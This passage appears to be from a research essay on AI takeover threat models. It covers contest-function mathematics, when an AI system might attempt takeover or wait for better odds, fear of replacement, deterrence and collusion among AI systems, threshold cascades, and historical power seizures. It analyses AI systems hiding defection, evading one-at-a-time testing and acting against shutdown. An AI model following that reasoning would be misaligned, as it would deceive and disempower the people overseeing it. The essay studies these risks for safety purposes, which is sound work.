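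The figure of ten is a rough guess about a future with superintelligence. There could be more companies, or copies of an AI could diverge once they are at work. But if Kokotajlo is right, a multipolar world with ten million AI workers might contain only ten parties whose agreement matters. He would have a democratic process decide the values of the ten minds, so that more people share in that power. This would work only if developers knew how to give an AI the values that people had chosen.

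### Groups of people who could already take over

No one person could take over the world today without other people's help. But Carlsmith points out that some groups of people may already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, at least over individual countries. The soldiers of most countries could probably overthrow their government if they all agreed to, yet most people don't worry much about this. He asks how much of this comfort comes from people's good values and how much from other factors, and whether those factors would also apply to AI systems.

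Carlsmith asks a smaller version of the same question: why doesn't a large group of people band together to steal one man's belongings? Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the theft would also be a nuisance to organize, each thief would get little, and there is no particular reason to target him.

These reasons don't all carry over to AI systems. A thousand thieves would get very little each from one house, but ten AI models that took over the world could each have a tenth of it, and copies that shared a goal wouldn't need to divide anything. AI systems would also have a particular reason to act against humans, because humans can retrain them or switch them off. Soldiers who seize power still need farmers and doctors, but Kokotajlo thinks that whoever controls all the AIs in the future won't need humans at all. If he is right, the AIs might not need them either.

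The comparison gives some reason for hope, because a group can have the power to take over for a long time without using it. People could also control AI systems in some ways that no government can control its soldiers, such as by recording everything they write to each other or giving them different goals. So the comparison is somewhat reassuring about a world with many different AI systems that people watch closely and that still depend on people, but much less so about a world with millions of copies of a few models.

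### What it would mean to have no single decisive opportunity

To rule out a unilateral opportunity, people would have to make sure that no single system could ever take over alone, even if it escaped from its developer. A gradual transition would help if rivals and defences kept up with each new model.

When takeover depends on coordination, there is no decisive opportunity as long as every group of AI systems that could win together is unable to coordinate. This could change without any system becoming more capable. A company may create the opportunity by accident if it connects two systems that previously had no contact, or replaces a human reviewer with an AI. Testing each system alone might reveal little, because a system that behaves well when it expects to act alone may behave differently when it expects others to join in.

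With short-term correlation, there may be times when human defences are so weak that several separate defections would overwhelm them, though no system could knowingly seize such an opportunity by itself. Such a period could begin with a war and end when people recover, so a slow transition might contain many dangerous periods or none.

The critics' claim that there is no decisive moment fits long-term correlation best. People might lose control through many separate defections over several years, and even in hindsight it might be unclear when it became too late. Barak's hope that failures would give warning is most reasonable in this case, because early defections would be visible long before the last one. People would still have to contain defections faster than new ones occurred.

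All four definitions also simplify by treating takeover as something AI systems either can or cannot do. Carlsmith accepts that the chance of success may instead rise gradually from one system to the next. Whether that would look like one decisive opportunity or a long period of growing danger depends on how steeply that chance rises with relative power.

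## Models of conflict: how the chance of success rises with relative power

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, formulas that give each side's chance of winning from the resources each commits. They have applied them to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying and sport. Carlsmith's four types leave open how steeply the chance of a successful takeover rises as AI systems gain power relative to humans, and the same formulas can help with that question. Nobody can use them to measure the danger, because there are no past AI takeovers to fit them to. But researchers can use them to find which assumptions would turn a slow shift of power into a sudden danger, and which would spread the danger over decades.

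### The ratio form

Gordon Tullock, an economist who worked on lobbying, used a formula in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources. Let a be the power of the AI side and h the power of the human side. The AI side's chance of winning is then

p = aᵐ / (aᵐ + hᵐ).

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of the contest. Two equal sides each have a 50% chance of winning, whatever the value of m. When one side is stronger, a higher m increases its chance of winning for the same gap in power.

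| Decisiveness (m) | Chance with 40% of total power | Chance with 60% of total power | Share of power needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 55% |

When the two sides have nearly equal power, each extra percentage point of total power that a side holds adds about m percentage points to its chance of winning. If the AI side's share grows by two points a year, its chance of winning takes 40 years to climb from 10% to 90% when m is 1, about 11 years when m is 5, and between five and six years when m is 10. In the last case, most of the change could happen while a government spent a few years debating its response.

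As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, however small its lead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that battles follow this pattern in the combat equations Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. The economist Joshua Gans's "jungle" model of AI, in which the stronger always wins, is the same limiting case. Here there is certainly a decisive moment, when the AI side passes half of total power. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery and power hardly matters.

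One way to understand m is as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a derivation in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factors vary a lot, m is low and the weaker side often wins. So two people who agree about how fast AI systems are gaining power could still disagree about whether there will be a decisive moment, if one expects more luck and confusion in a conflict than the other does.

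An advantage for defenders instead moves the steep part of the curve to a higher share of total power and leaves it about as steep. Suppose each unit of human power counts double, because people hold the buildings, the power stations and the legal authority. The steep part then moves from one half to two thirds of total power. With m at 10, an AI side with 60% of total power has a 5% chance of success instead of 98%, but with 70% its chance is already 82%.

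### The difference form

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form had some odd consequences. A side that commits nothing loses everything, even to an opponent that commits almost nothing. In real conflicts, people who surrender often keep something, since the victor would find it expensive to track down and seize all they have. He therefore proposed a second formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources:

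p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(h − a))).

Here exp is the exponential function, and k corresponds to m in the ratio form. Hirshleifer suggests using the ratio form for near-ideal conflicts, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. The difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. It also fits the military experience that an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, because the curve is steepest at parity.

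A conflict with AI systems could fit either model. An AI system might find a kind of refuge by hiding copies of itself on servers that nobody checks, but software doesn't get tired.

The choice between the two forms matters most when both sides are growing. If the AI side has 40 units of power, the human side has 60, and k is 0.1, the difference form gives the AI side a 12% chance of success. If both sides then double, to 80 and 120, that chance drops to 2% because the gap has doubled. In the ratio form, the chance stays the same because the AI side still has 40% of the total. If the AI side later gets 60% of the larger total, the difference form gives it a 98% chance, compared with 88% for the same share of the original total. So if the difference form is right, an economic boom that increases the power of humans and AI systems by the same proportion would make a conflict between them more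 decisive.

Skaperdas had shown in earlier work which assumptions lead to each form. Both forms assume that a side's chance rises with its own effort, that two sides that swap efforts also swap chances, and that the odds between any two parties don't depend on a third. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves their chances unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does. The choice between them therefore depends on whether relative or absolute gaps in power matter.

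The assumption about third parties is the most worrying one in a world with many AI systems, because whether system A can beat the humans may depend a great deal on what system B does, and B might join either side. Jia and colleagues report that some empirical research finds that this assumption fails in many real contests, even without AI.

### Estimates from real battles

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted both forms to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of troops on each side. The ratio form did slightly better, correctly predicting 68% of the results against 65% for the difference form. The estimated m was about 0.70, which implies that an army with 60% of the troops won only about 57% of the time. The estimate for 188 observations from the Second World War was 3.42, which would give a side with 60% of the strength an 80% chance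 of winning. The Second World War data include only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so they cannot be used to test the difference form.

One set of records measures strength by counting soldiers, and the other by estimating combat power. A better measure of strength predicts winners better, and this alone would raise the estimate of m, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't necessarily mean that war became more decisive as technology improved.

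There are also more general reasons to be cautious about these models. Jia and colleagues think real data can't distinguish between the leading formulas in practice. Researchers can count soldiers or casualties, but morale, intelligence and logistics also decide battles and are hard to quantify. How much each side commits also depends on how the contest is going. In an earlier study of professional basketball, Jia excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players.

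All of these problems would be worse for AI. Nobody knows how to combine computing power, money, robots, access to networks and people's trust into a single measure of power, and without one, m cannot be estimated. The existing estimates, between 0.7 and 3.4, still show that a value like 10 needs justification. But they come from single battles between human armies, and coups may be a closer comparison.

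*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference form of the contest function to two states racing to build superintelligence. The leader's chance of getting there first depends on its lead divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. A lead of 0.1 on the paper's scale gives it a 73% chance if σ is 0.1 and 62% if σ is 0.2. If the two states start level and one races while the other pauses for safety, the racer's chance is 82% with the lower σ and 68% with the higher. The model describes a contest between humans over AI, and includes loss of control only as a 15% risk of catastrophe when the winner has raced. It can't be used to estimate an AI system's chance of defeating humanity, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of σ.

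### How a smooth chance can lead to a sudden attempt

So far p has been a chance that somebody else could calculate. An AI system would also have to decide whether to take it. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value it places on a failed one, and B the value of continuing to cooperate. An attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the system prefers attempting takeover when

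p > (B − F) / (S − F).

The right-hand side is the system's attempt threshold. If success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 60, the threshold is a 60% chance of success. If cooperation is worth only 20, the threshold falls to 20%. A system that values cooperation at least as much as success will never make an attempt.

Suppose the AI system from the discussion of Barak's review, whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, will attempt a takeover once that chance reaches 23%. It works as usual through day 22 and tries to take over on day 23, although its chance has risen by only one point since the day before and its goals haven't changed. Its behaviour over the first 22 days would have shown no trend.

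This is a problem for Barak's expectation that a tendency to act covertly would change continuously from one model to the next. The tendency may well be continuous, with thresholds and chances of success changing smoothly, while observable behaviour jumps. However, an attempt with a 23% chance of success fails about three times in four. A sudden attempt therefore need not mark a decisive defection opportunity, which comes only when success is probable. Systems with low thresholds act before that point and will usually give people a warning, while systems with high thresholds may let the first good opportunity pass and act later, when they are even more likely to win.

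The human side can change its behaviour abruptly too. In Hirshleifer's difference form, each side weighs the value of the prize against the cost of the resources it commits. With k at 0.04 and a cost of 1 per unit, a side that values the prize at 100 or less does best to commit nothing, whatever its opponent does. If only one side's valuation rises to 110, that side does best to commit about 16 units, which gives it a 65% chance of winning. If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first commits about 66 units and the second commits nothing but still has a 7% chance.

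*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) finds that this model has four kinds of stable outcome, which are peace, submission, insurgency and war. In an insurgency, the stronger side maintains a steady force while the weaker one switches unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking in strength. A gradual change in abilities or costs can tip the contest from one outcome into another. If the weaker side's costs fall, for example, submission can give way to insurgency and then to war. Ewerhart illustrates these changes with historical cases but doesn't test them. For AI, the model suggests a possibility besides takeover and peace, in which people might hold power for a long time against AI systems that attack now and then.

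### Waiting, and the fear of being replaced

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies a similar choice but assumes that takeover always succeeds. An AI agent earns the same reward in every period, values each period 1% less than the one before, and faces a fixed chance each period that people will shut it down permanently. If that chance is 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward to the agent, and takeover is worth 99 minus a one-off loss from the conflict. The agent therefore confronts humans unless it would lose more than about 49 periods' reward in the conflict.

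If success is uncertain, the agent attempts takeover only when its chance of success exceeds a threshold. This threshold is about 51% if conflict causes no extra losses and failure is worth zero to the agent. It rises to 92% if the risk of shutdown is 0.1% per period, because cooperation is then worth more, and falls to 17% if the risk is 5%. An AI system that expects people to replace it soon has less to lose, so it will accept a lower chance of success.

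Nothing changes over time in Saklakov's model, so the agent acts either at once or never. In a gradual transition the odds do change, and a system whose chance of success is rising may gain by waiting even after it has passed its threshold. For example, suppose a system's chance starts at zero and rises one percentage point a day, and each day there is a 2% risk that its developer replaces it, which it regards as no better than failure. If we ignore any value it gets from cooperating in the meantime, waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as 0.98 × (p + 0.01) is greater than p, where p is its current chance, so it waits until its chance is 49%. It waits only until 19% if the daily risk of replacement is 5%, and until 99% if the risk is 1%.

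In this example, when each system that is removed is followed by another that has the same aims and starts again from zero, frequent replacement helps only if people learn from the failed attempts. It forces each system to act at poor odds, but the first successful takeover still comes after about 170 days on average in all three cases. People see an average of about four failed attempts beforehand if the daily risk of replacement is 5%, about one if it is 2%, and almost none if it is 1%.

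The example depends on the new system starting from nothing and the old one minding that it is replaced. A real successor might inherit its predecessor's access to servers and accounts. And if a system expects its successor to share its goals, as in the case Greenblatt put to Barak, it loses little by being replaced and can wait.

### What diversity changes

If there are several AI systems, they may have different thresholds, and the least patient one will act first. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let N systems have independent thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the chance of success rise slowly and be the same for whichever system makes an attempt. On average, the first attempt comes when

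p = 1 / (N + 1).

With one system, the first attempt comes on average at 0.5. With nine, it comes at 0.1, so it will probably fail and people will learn that they have a problem. Perfectly correlated systems all have the same threshold, so a million of them are equivalent to one. If Kokotajlo's ten minds were independent, the first attempt would come on average at about 0.09.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out what happens after the first attempt. Having more systems gives people an earlier warning. If they respond to the first failure by making all the other systems safe, the risk of takeover is 10% with nine systems, compared with 50% with one. If they do nothing and the chance of success keeps rising, the other eight systems make their own attempts at better and better odds, and the probability that at least one of the nine succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8%.

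How much time a warning gives depends on how decisive the contest is. In the earlier example, the AI side's share of power grows by two percentage points a year. Its chance of success takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 50% if m is 1, but less than three years if m is 10. In a very decisive contest, even systems with quite different thresholds for acting would therefore act within a few years of each other.

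The assumption that thresholds are spread evenly may also be wrong. If they all lie between 0.6 and 1, the first attempt comes on average at 0.8 with one system and at 0.64 with nine, so adding systems no longer produces an early attempt that is likely to fail. The assumption that thresholds are independent is also questionable when companies use similar data and methods. If there is an even chance that all nine systems share one threshold, and they are otherwise independent, the average for the first attempt rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

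The systems are also unlikely to have the same chance of success. The system with the lowest threshold for acting might be a weak one whose clumsy attempt reveals little about the strong ones. Systems may misjudge their chances. Overconfident ones would act early and give more warning, while overcautious ones would keep waiting even after they could win. The calculation also assumes that the systems neither join nor oppose one another, and bargains or threats between them could change the result completely.

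### Many small contests

A takeover need not be a single battle. AI systems and people might instead compete in a long series of small contests over, say, who controls a company's accounts, a data centre or a contract to run a port. Mathematicians call the simplest version of this the gambler's ruin problem. Two players start with equal stakes and bet one unit at a time until one of them has nothing left. If a player wins each bet with probability w and needs n more wins than losses to finish the game, that player's overall chance is

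1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w)ⁿ).

Suppose the AI side has a 55% chance of winning each contest, and the first side to lead by a set number of wins is the overall winner. If the required lead is five, the AI side's overall chance is about 73%. If it is twenty, the chance is about 98%. Luck evens out more over a longer series, so a small but lasting edge makes victory nearly certain.

If each small contest follows the ratio form with exponent m, and a side must win n more contests than its opponent to win the series, then the whole series also follows the ratio form, with exponent m × n. Hwang's estimate of 0.70 for seventeenth-century battles implies that the larger army has only a modest advantage in a single battle. In a war that a side must win by ten net battles, however, the overall exponent would be 7, and a side with 60% of the troops would win about 94% of the time. This is one reason that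 low estimates of m for single battles are not very reassuring.

The series with twenty net wins would last about 190 contests on average. Hardly any of the early contests would matter by itself, and losing the first would reduce the AI side's overall chance by less than half a percentage point. Such a history would have no decisive moment, even though the AI side was the strong favourite from the start. People would also win a large share of the contests and might reasonably think that things were under control.

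The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the stronger side's chance of winning each contest stays at 55%. The winner of one contest might gain resources that help it win the next, as when a company that wins customers can buy better equipment. People might also study their defeats and improve, as Barak expects. Even a small improvement could change the outcome. If people raise their chance in each contest from 45% to 50% before the first contest, their overall chance rises from 2% to 50%. If they improve only after fifteen net defeats, when five more would make them lose for good, their overall chance from that point is one in eight.

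## Models of deterrence: would other AI systems stop one that defects?

An AI system that took over the world would take power from other AI systems as well as from people. A rival with different goals would lose its chance to pursue them, so it has a reason to warn people about the attempt or fight it. If enough systems would do this, and a potential defector knows it, defection may never look worth the risk, even to a system that could defeat humans who had no AI help. But the other systems could also stand aside, or join the defector in return for a share of power.

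### What a defector risks

In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI system attacks its rival as soon as it can. When they extend the model so that the leader weighs the possible results, its decision depends heavily on how much it would lose by failing. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than not attacking, it will attack however small its chance of success. The rival could penalize a failed attack by striking back. It could also refuse to trade, which would hurt an attacker that depended on goods the rival is better at making. Without a substantial penalty of this kind, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack almost always.

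A penalty for failure also raises the attempt threshold. In the earlier example, with success worth 100 and cooperation 60, the threshold was 60%. If rivals would punish failure so harshly that it is worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 80%. Their resistance would also lower the system's chance of success, which might then never reach the threshold.

Having more rivals also helps deter an attacker, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat all of them. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attacker is at least 92% sure of beating a single rival. If it had to beat five such rivals, with an independent 92% chance against each, its chance of beating them all would be about 66%. Against ten, it would be about 43%. But if all ten ran the same flawed software, one attack might work on all of them, which would bring the attacker's chance back close to 92%.

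An attacker may also not know whether it is ahead. Suppose one of two systems is 26 weeks ahead, an attack takes 10 weeks to prepare, and a defence takes 5. The leader can strike 21 weeks before the follower has a defence. An attack by the follower would fail, because the leader could have a defence ready long before it. A system that doesn't know whether it is the leader or the follower therefore has only an even chance of winning if it attacks, and if it is the follower, it may be destroyed while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that such a system will lean towards defending itself.

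These models describe AI systems attacking each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that theirs fits a conflict with humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Deterrence between AI systems would benefit people indirectly. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably not be aligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be. People might also find partners among the rest, as small states do in alliances. This protection depends on the other nine tenths not agreeing among themselves.

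### What the other systems would need

Other AI systems can stop a defector only if somebody notices the attempt. Satellites can detect an army gathering at a border, but an AI system that plants back doors in other systems' software may do nothing visible until it uses them. A system that audits the defector's code has a much better chance of noticing than one that only trades with it.

The response also has to come in time. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model wins even if both systems start on the same day. They think this may often be true of computer security when both sides invest little. For example, if a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender has repaired a different one. The defender is likely to be safe only after finding nearly all of them.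 Automatic tools for finding and repairing flaws could therefore help a great deal if defenders had them first.

To deter a defector, a threat to resist must also be believable. Once a defector controls half the world's data centres, a rival might do better by making peace than by carrying out its threat. And if there are twenty rivals, each would prefer that the others do the fighting. A rival would lose less by reporting a defector to people than by fighting it, so a threat to report is easier to believe. But that threat deters only while people can still act on the report.

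Finally, the other systems must have something to lose if the defector succeeds, and those that expect people to replace them soon may have very little. People could give AI systems a stake in the present order by letting them own property and make contracts, though this would also give them resources.

Governments might use deterrence too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Expecting sabotage would discourage every state from trying. Large data centres are at least easier to detect than an AI system's intentions. Such threats might keep one country's systems from getting far ahead, but they wouldn't stop systems already at work in several countries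 from acting together.

### Why two sides may fight when both would gain from a deal

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational opponents fight anyway. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's answer to AI systems and people.

In Fearon's bargaining model, two sides want shares of the same resources. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. They may fail to agree on one if they disagree about who would win, or if one side can't trust the other to keep its word.

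If each side privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning, war seems worth 56% of the total to each, and no split can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks AI systems and people are especially likely to disagree about their chances. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars like this to learn from. Both sides also have reasons to bluff. Some people may even refuse to believe that an AI system could be an opponent, and so treat their own victory as certain.

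Goldstein therefore recommends better measurement of AI capabilities. But in his earlier work with Kirk-Giannini, he favoured making AI systems less certain of their rivals' capabilities, because a system that doesn't know it is ahead is less likely to attack. These recommendations are in tension, since a good public test might stop people and AI systems from fighting because of a misjudgement, but the strongest system might also learn from it that it is ahead.

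The problem of trust arises when power is shifting. Suppose people and AI systems have the same amount of resources to divide this year and next year. A war this year would destroy 20% of both years' resources, and the winner would take the rest. People would have an 80% chance of winning, so the war would be worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 years' resources to them.

If people keep the peace, they can get at most everything this year, which is worth 1. If their chance of winning then falls to 20%, the AI side needs to offer them only 0.16 next year, for a total of 1.16, so they do better by attacking at once. The AI side would promise them more next year, but nothing would make it keep the promise. If people's chance fell only to 50%, they could count on 0.4 next year and 1.4 in all, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

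Goldstein reports that Fearon later argued that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining when power shifts continuously, and Goldstein considers sudden jumps in AI capability among the most dangerous kinds of shift. This favours a gradual transition, but the terms of the peace could still be terrible for people. At every stage they might prefer a small concession to a war. After enough concessions, they would have lost control without any attack, and the AI side could keep the peace by offering them almost nothing.

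Some concessions change the balance of power in every later dispute. AI systems weaken their position if they accept an off switch, and people weaken theirs if they let AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little of it would make the AI systems a little more powerful.

Goldstein also expects a war with AI systems to be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and people may be unable to attack the systems' data centres without destroying the human cities around them.

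His analysis treats AI systems and people as two sides, each able to act as a group, and covers only AI systems of roughly human power. He accepts that far stronger systems would have no more need to bargain than a person stepping on an ant-hill has. He calls human-level power a wide middle range, but if AI systems pass through it quickly, the two sides may have little time to bargain.

### Deals that leave people out

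AI systems could also bargain with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly assume they won't, for Fearon's reasons. Concessions from a weaker system would make the stronger one even stronger, and it would still gain by attacking. Systems that trust each other so little would also struggle to plan a joint takeover.

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, published a different model, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. It assumes that advanced AI systems can make promises that others can check, perhaps with tools that show how a system makes decisions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, first decide how to bind themselves and how much to learn about each other. Each eventually settles on a program, a procedure for making demands that takes the other's program into account. For example, Alice's program might demand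 everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

The two programs then bargain. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, each does what it said it would do without a deal, which could be to leave the resource alone or to fight. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents predict each other well enough to avoid this. So binding promises could also lead to wars that more flexible agents would avoid.

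DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might bargain over things such as computing power and the written rules for how a successor they train together should behave. People have a large interest in these decisions but might have no say in them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, two countries' AI systems make a treaty of this kind.

Suppose people hold 40 units of power and AI systems A and B hold 30 each, and any two of the three can defeat the third without losing any power themselves. A offers to split the people's 40 with B, which would leave each AI system with 50. People could offer B 55 to help them against A, and still end up with 45. A would then lose everything, so it could offer B 60. The party left out can always make a better offer, so the party that can make a binding promise first has a great advantage.

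If A and B can check each other's promises but can't rely on people's, they are likely to make a deal with each other rather than with people. Human laws and contracts could help if AI systems had reason to trust people to honour them. DiGiovanni's model can't show how often people would be left out, because it has only two agents and doesn't include their developers' choices. It does show why conflicting goals aren't enough to keep AI systems from cooperating.

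### Joining the likely winner

In international relations theory, states "balance" when they unite against the strongest power and "bandwagon" when they join it. Beren Millidge expects AI systems to balance. He compares them to players of multiplayer strategy games, who use land to earn money, money to hire soldiers, and soldiers to take more land. Against simple computer opponents, the leading player soon becomes unstoppable. Human opponents can anticipate this and form an alliance, because a leader that can beat any one of them usually can't beat several at once.

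Millidge therefore thinks that many AI systems would probably end up in coalitions of about equal strength, unless the first improved itself so fast that it won before the others could unite. But he points out that players of these games compete for a fixed prize, while AI systems could agree to share a growing one. A balance between AI systems also might not protect people, even if it protected the systems from each other.

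Whether a system joins or resists should depend on how likely the takeover is to succeed. Let q be that chance, and suppose a system values being part of a successful takeover at 80, being on the side that defeats one at 60, and losing on either side at 0. It joins if

80q > 60(1 − q),

which means if q is above 43%. If it expects the defector to share so little that success is worth only 20 to it, it joins only above 75%. A defector with a reputation for sharing would therefore be more dangerous than an equally strong one that nobody trusts.

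But q also depends on what the other systems do. If each expects the rest to resist, the attempt will probably fail, and each does best to resist. If each expects the rest to join, the same systems with the same goals may all do better by joining. A small change in what they expect could switch them from resisting to joining, or from joining to resisting.

### How deterrence can collapse

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied changes of this kind in crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. He imagines 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the riot grows one person at a time until it includes all 100. If the person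 with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, nobody joins the first rioter. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

People in this model join more readily as the riot grows because the police are less likely to catch any one of them. AI systems that fear one another's resistance would have an even stronger reason to join a takeover as it grows, since each system that joins is one fewer to resist it. If 100 AI systems had the same thresholds as the 100 people, developers who tested them one at a time would find that 99 behaved well, though all 100 would defect if they were together.

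Granovetter also considers crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the average stays the same but the thresholds become more spread out, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2.

In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them make occasional mistakes, at an average rate of about 3%. They simulated groups of 100 at the critical spread of thresholds. Without mistakes, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the groups, and almost no one did in the rest. With mistakes, every group rioted within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, because more people meant more chances for someone to act early and set off the rest. Groups of ten remained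 hard to predict.

If millions of AI agents make their own decisions with a little randomness, people probably shouldn't rely on the absence of an instigator. However, nobody in these simulations arrests the early rioters, whereas people could quickly shut down each defector and keep the number of defectors too low to set off the others. If Kokotajlo is right that there will be only about ten distinct minds, the results for small groups may be a better guide. If all the copies of a mind share a threshold of 25, none would defect unless some accident made at least 25 of them do so.

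*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that such collapses surprise nearly everyone because people who oppose their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakeable can therefore lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, the economist Timur Kuran recalls that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

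AI systems willing to defect would all have the same reason to hide it, so years of good behaviour could look the same whether deterrence was strong or about to fail. But they would also be hiding it from each other, so two systems that would each defect if the other did may both keep cooperating as long as neither can find out that the other is willing.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

Other AI systems are most likely to stop a defector if several are about equally strong, defences are quick to prepare, and the systems would lose something they value in a takeover. It also matters that the first few act promptly, because systems may have thresholds for resisting just as they have thresholds for joining. One early report that people act on could encourage other systems to report too.

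AI systems are more likely to make a deal at people's expense if they can trust each other's promises more than they can trust people's, and if people hold a lot of resources that they can't defend. The other systems are more likely to rush to join a defector if its lead grows faster than an alliance can form against it, and if they believe that it will share its gains.

Gradual progress helps with some of these conditions because it tends to keep leads short and shifts in power small. But over the same years, AI systems may get better at checking each other's promises, and people may have less to offer an AI ally. Deterrence could therefore work well early in a slow transition and fail later, even if no system ever pulls far ahead.

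## Historical cases: slow shifts of power and sudden seizures of control

Models of conflict and deterrence can show how a slow shift of power might end in a sudden attempt at takeover, but not how often this happens, and history offers some evidence. People have often gained power over others gradually, as servants, traders or ministers, and some of them eventually took control openly. To judge whether the date remembered as the takeover was the decisive moment, it helps to know who held real power beforehand, what the seizure changed, and whether anyone could have reversed it.

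### The Frankish mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Over time, the kings left much of their work to the mayor of the palace, an official who began as head of the royal household and came to control royal land and the army. The mayor Pepin of Herstal dominated the whole kingdom after winning a battle at Tertry in 687. When a king died in 737, Pepin's son Charles Martel left the throne empty and governed until his own death in 741. Charles's sons faced revolts, and in 743 they put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne, probably to make their own rule look more legitimate.

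In 751 one of these sons, also called Pepin, made himself king. According to Frankish annals, he first asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for kings to have no power, and the pope replied that the man with the power should have the title. Pepin then had Childeric's long hair, a mark of royalty, cut off, and sent him to a monastery.

Pepin already held nearly all the real power. By deposing Childeric in 751, he gained a title he could pass on to his son Charlemagne and removed a figure around whom rivals might have gathered. The Merovingians never returned. Any chance they had of recovering power had probably gone decades earlier, though nobody can say in which year. Most of the story comes from writers who supported Pepin's family and had reason to make the last Merovingians look useless.

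### The East India Company in Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600, and for about 150 years it was mainly a trading business with some fortified posts. In Bengal it depended on the permission of the Mughal emperor and his governor, the nawab, who by the eighteenth century ruled almost independently. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it for the Company early the next year, then joined a plot against the nawab with some of Bengal's bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders.

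At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar and others kept most of the larger army out of the fighting. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company enormous sums.

Many people in Bengal could reasonably have seen Plassey as one more change of nawab. The Company could now choose who ruled, but its position was not yet secure. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, who built up an army, turned against the Company and allied with the emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. The Company defeated them at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and from then on Bengal's taxes paid for the army that controlled it. Local rulers therefore had at least one serious chance to reverse the result of Plassey, and a much worse one once the Company had the revenue.

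### Germany from January to March 1933

The Nazi party's share of the vote in German national elections rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, then fell to 33.1% that November. Parliament had already lost much of its influence, because chancellors had governed since 1930 largely through President Paul von Hindenburg's emergency decrees. Hindenburg, the army and a small circle of conservative politicians held the real power. These politicians persuaded Hindenburg to make Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The cabinet included only two other Nazis, and the politicians expected to control Hitler.

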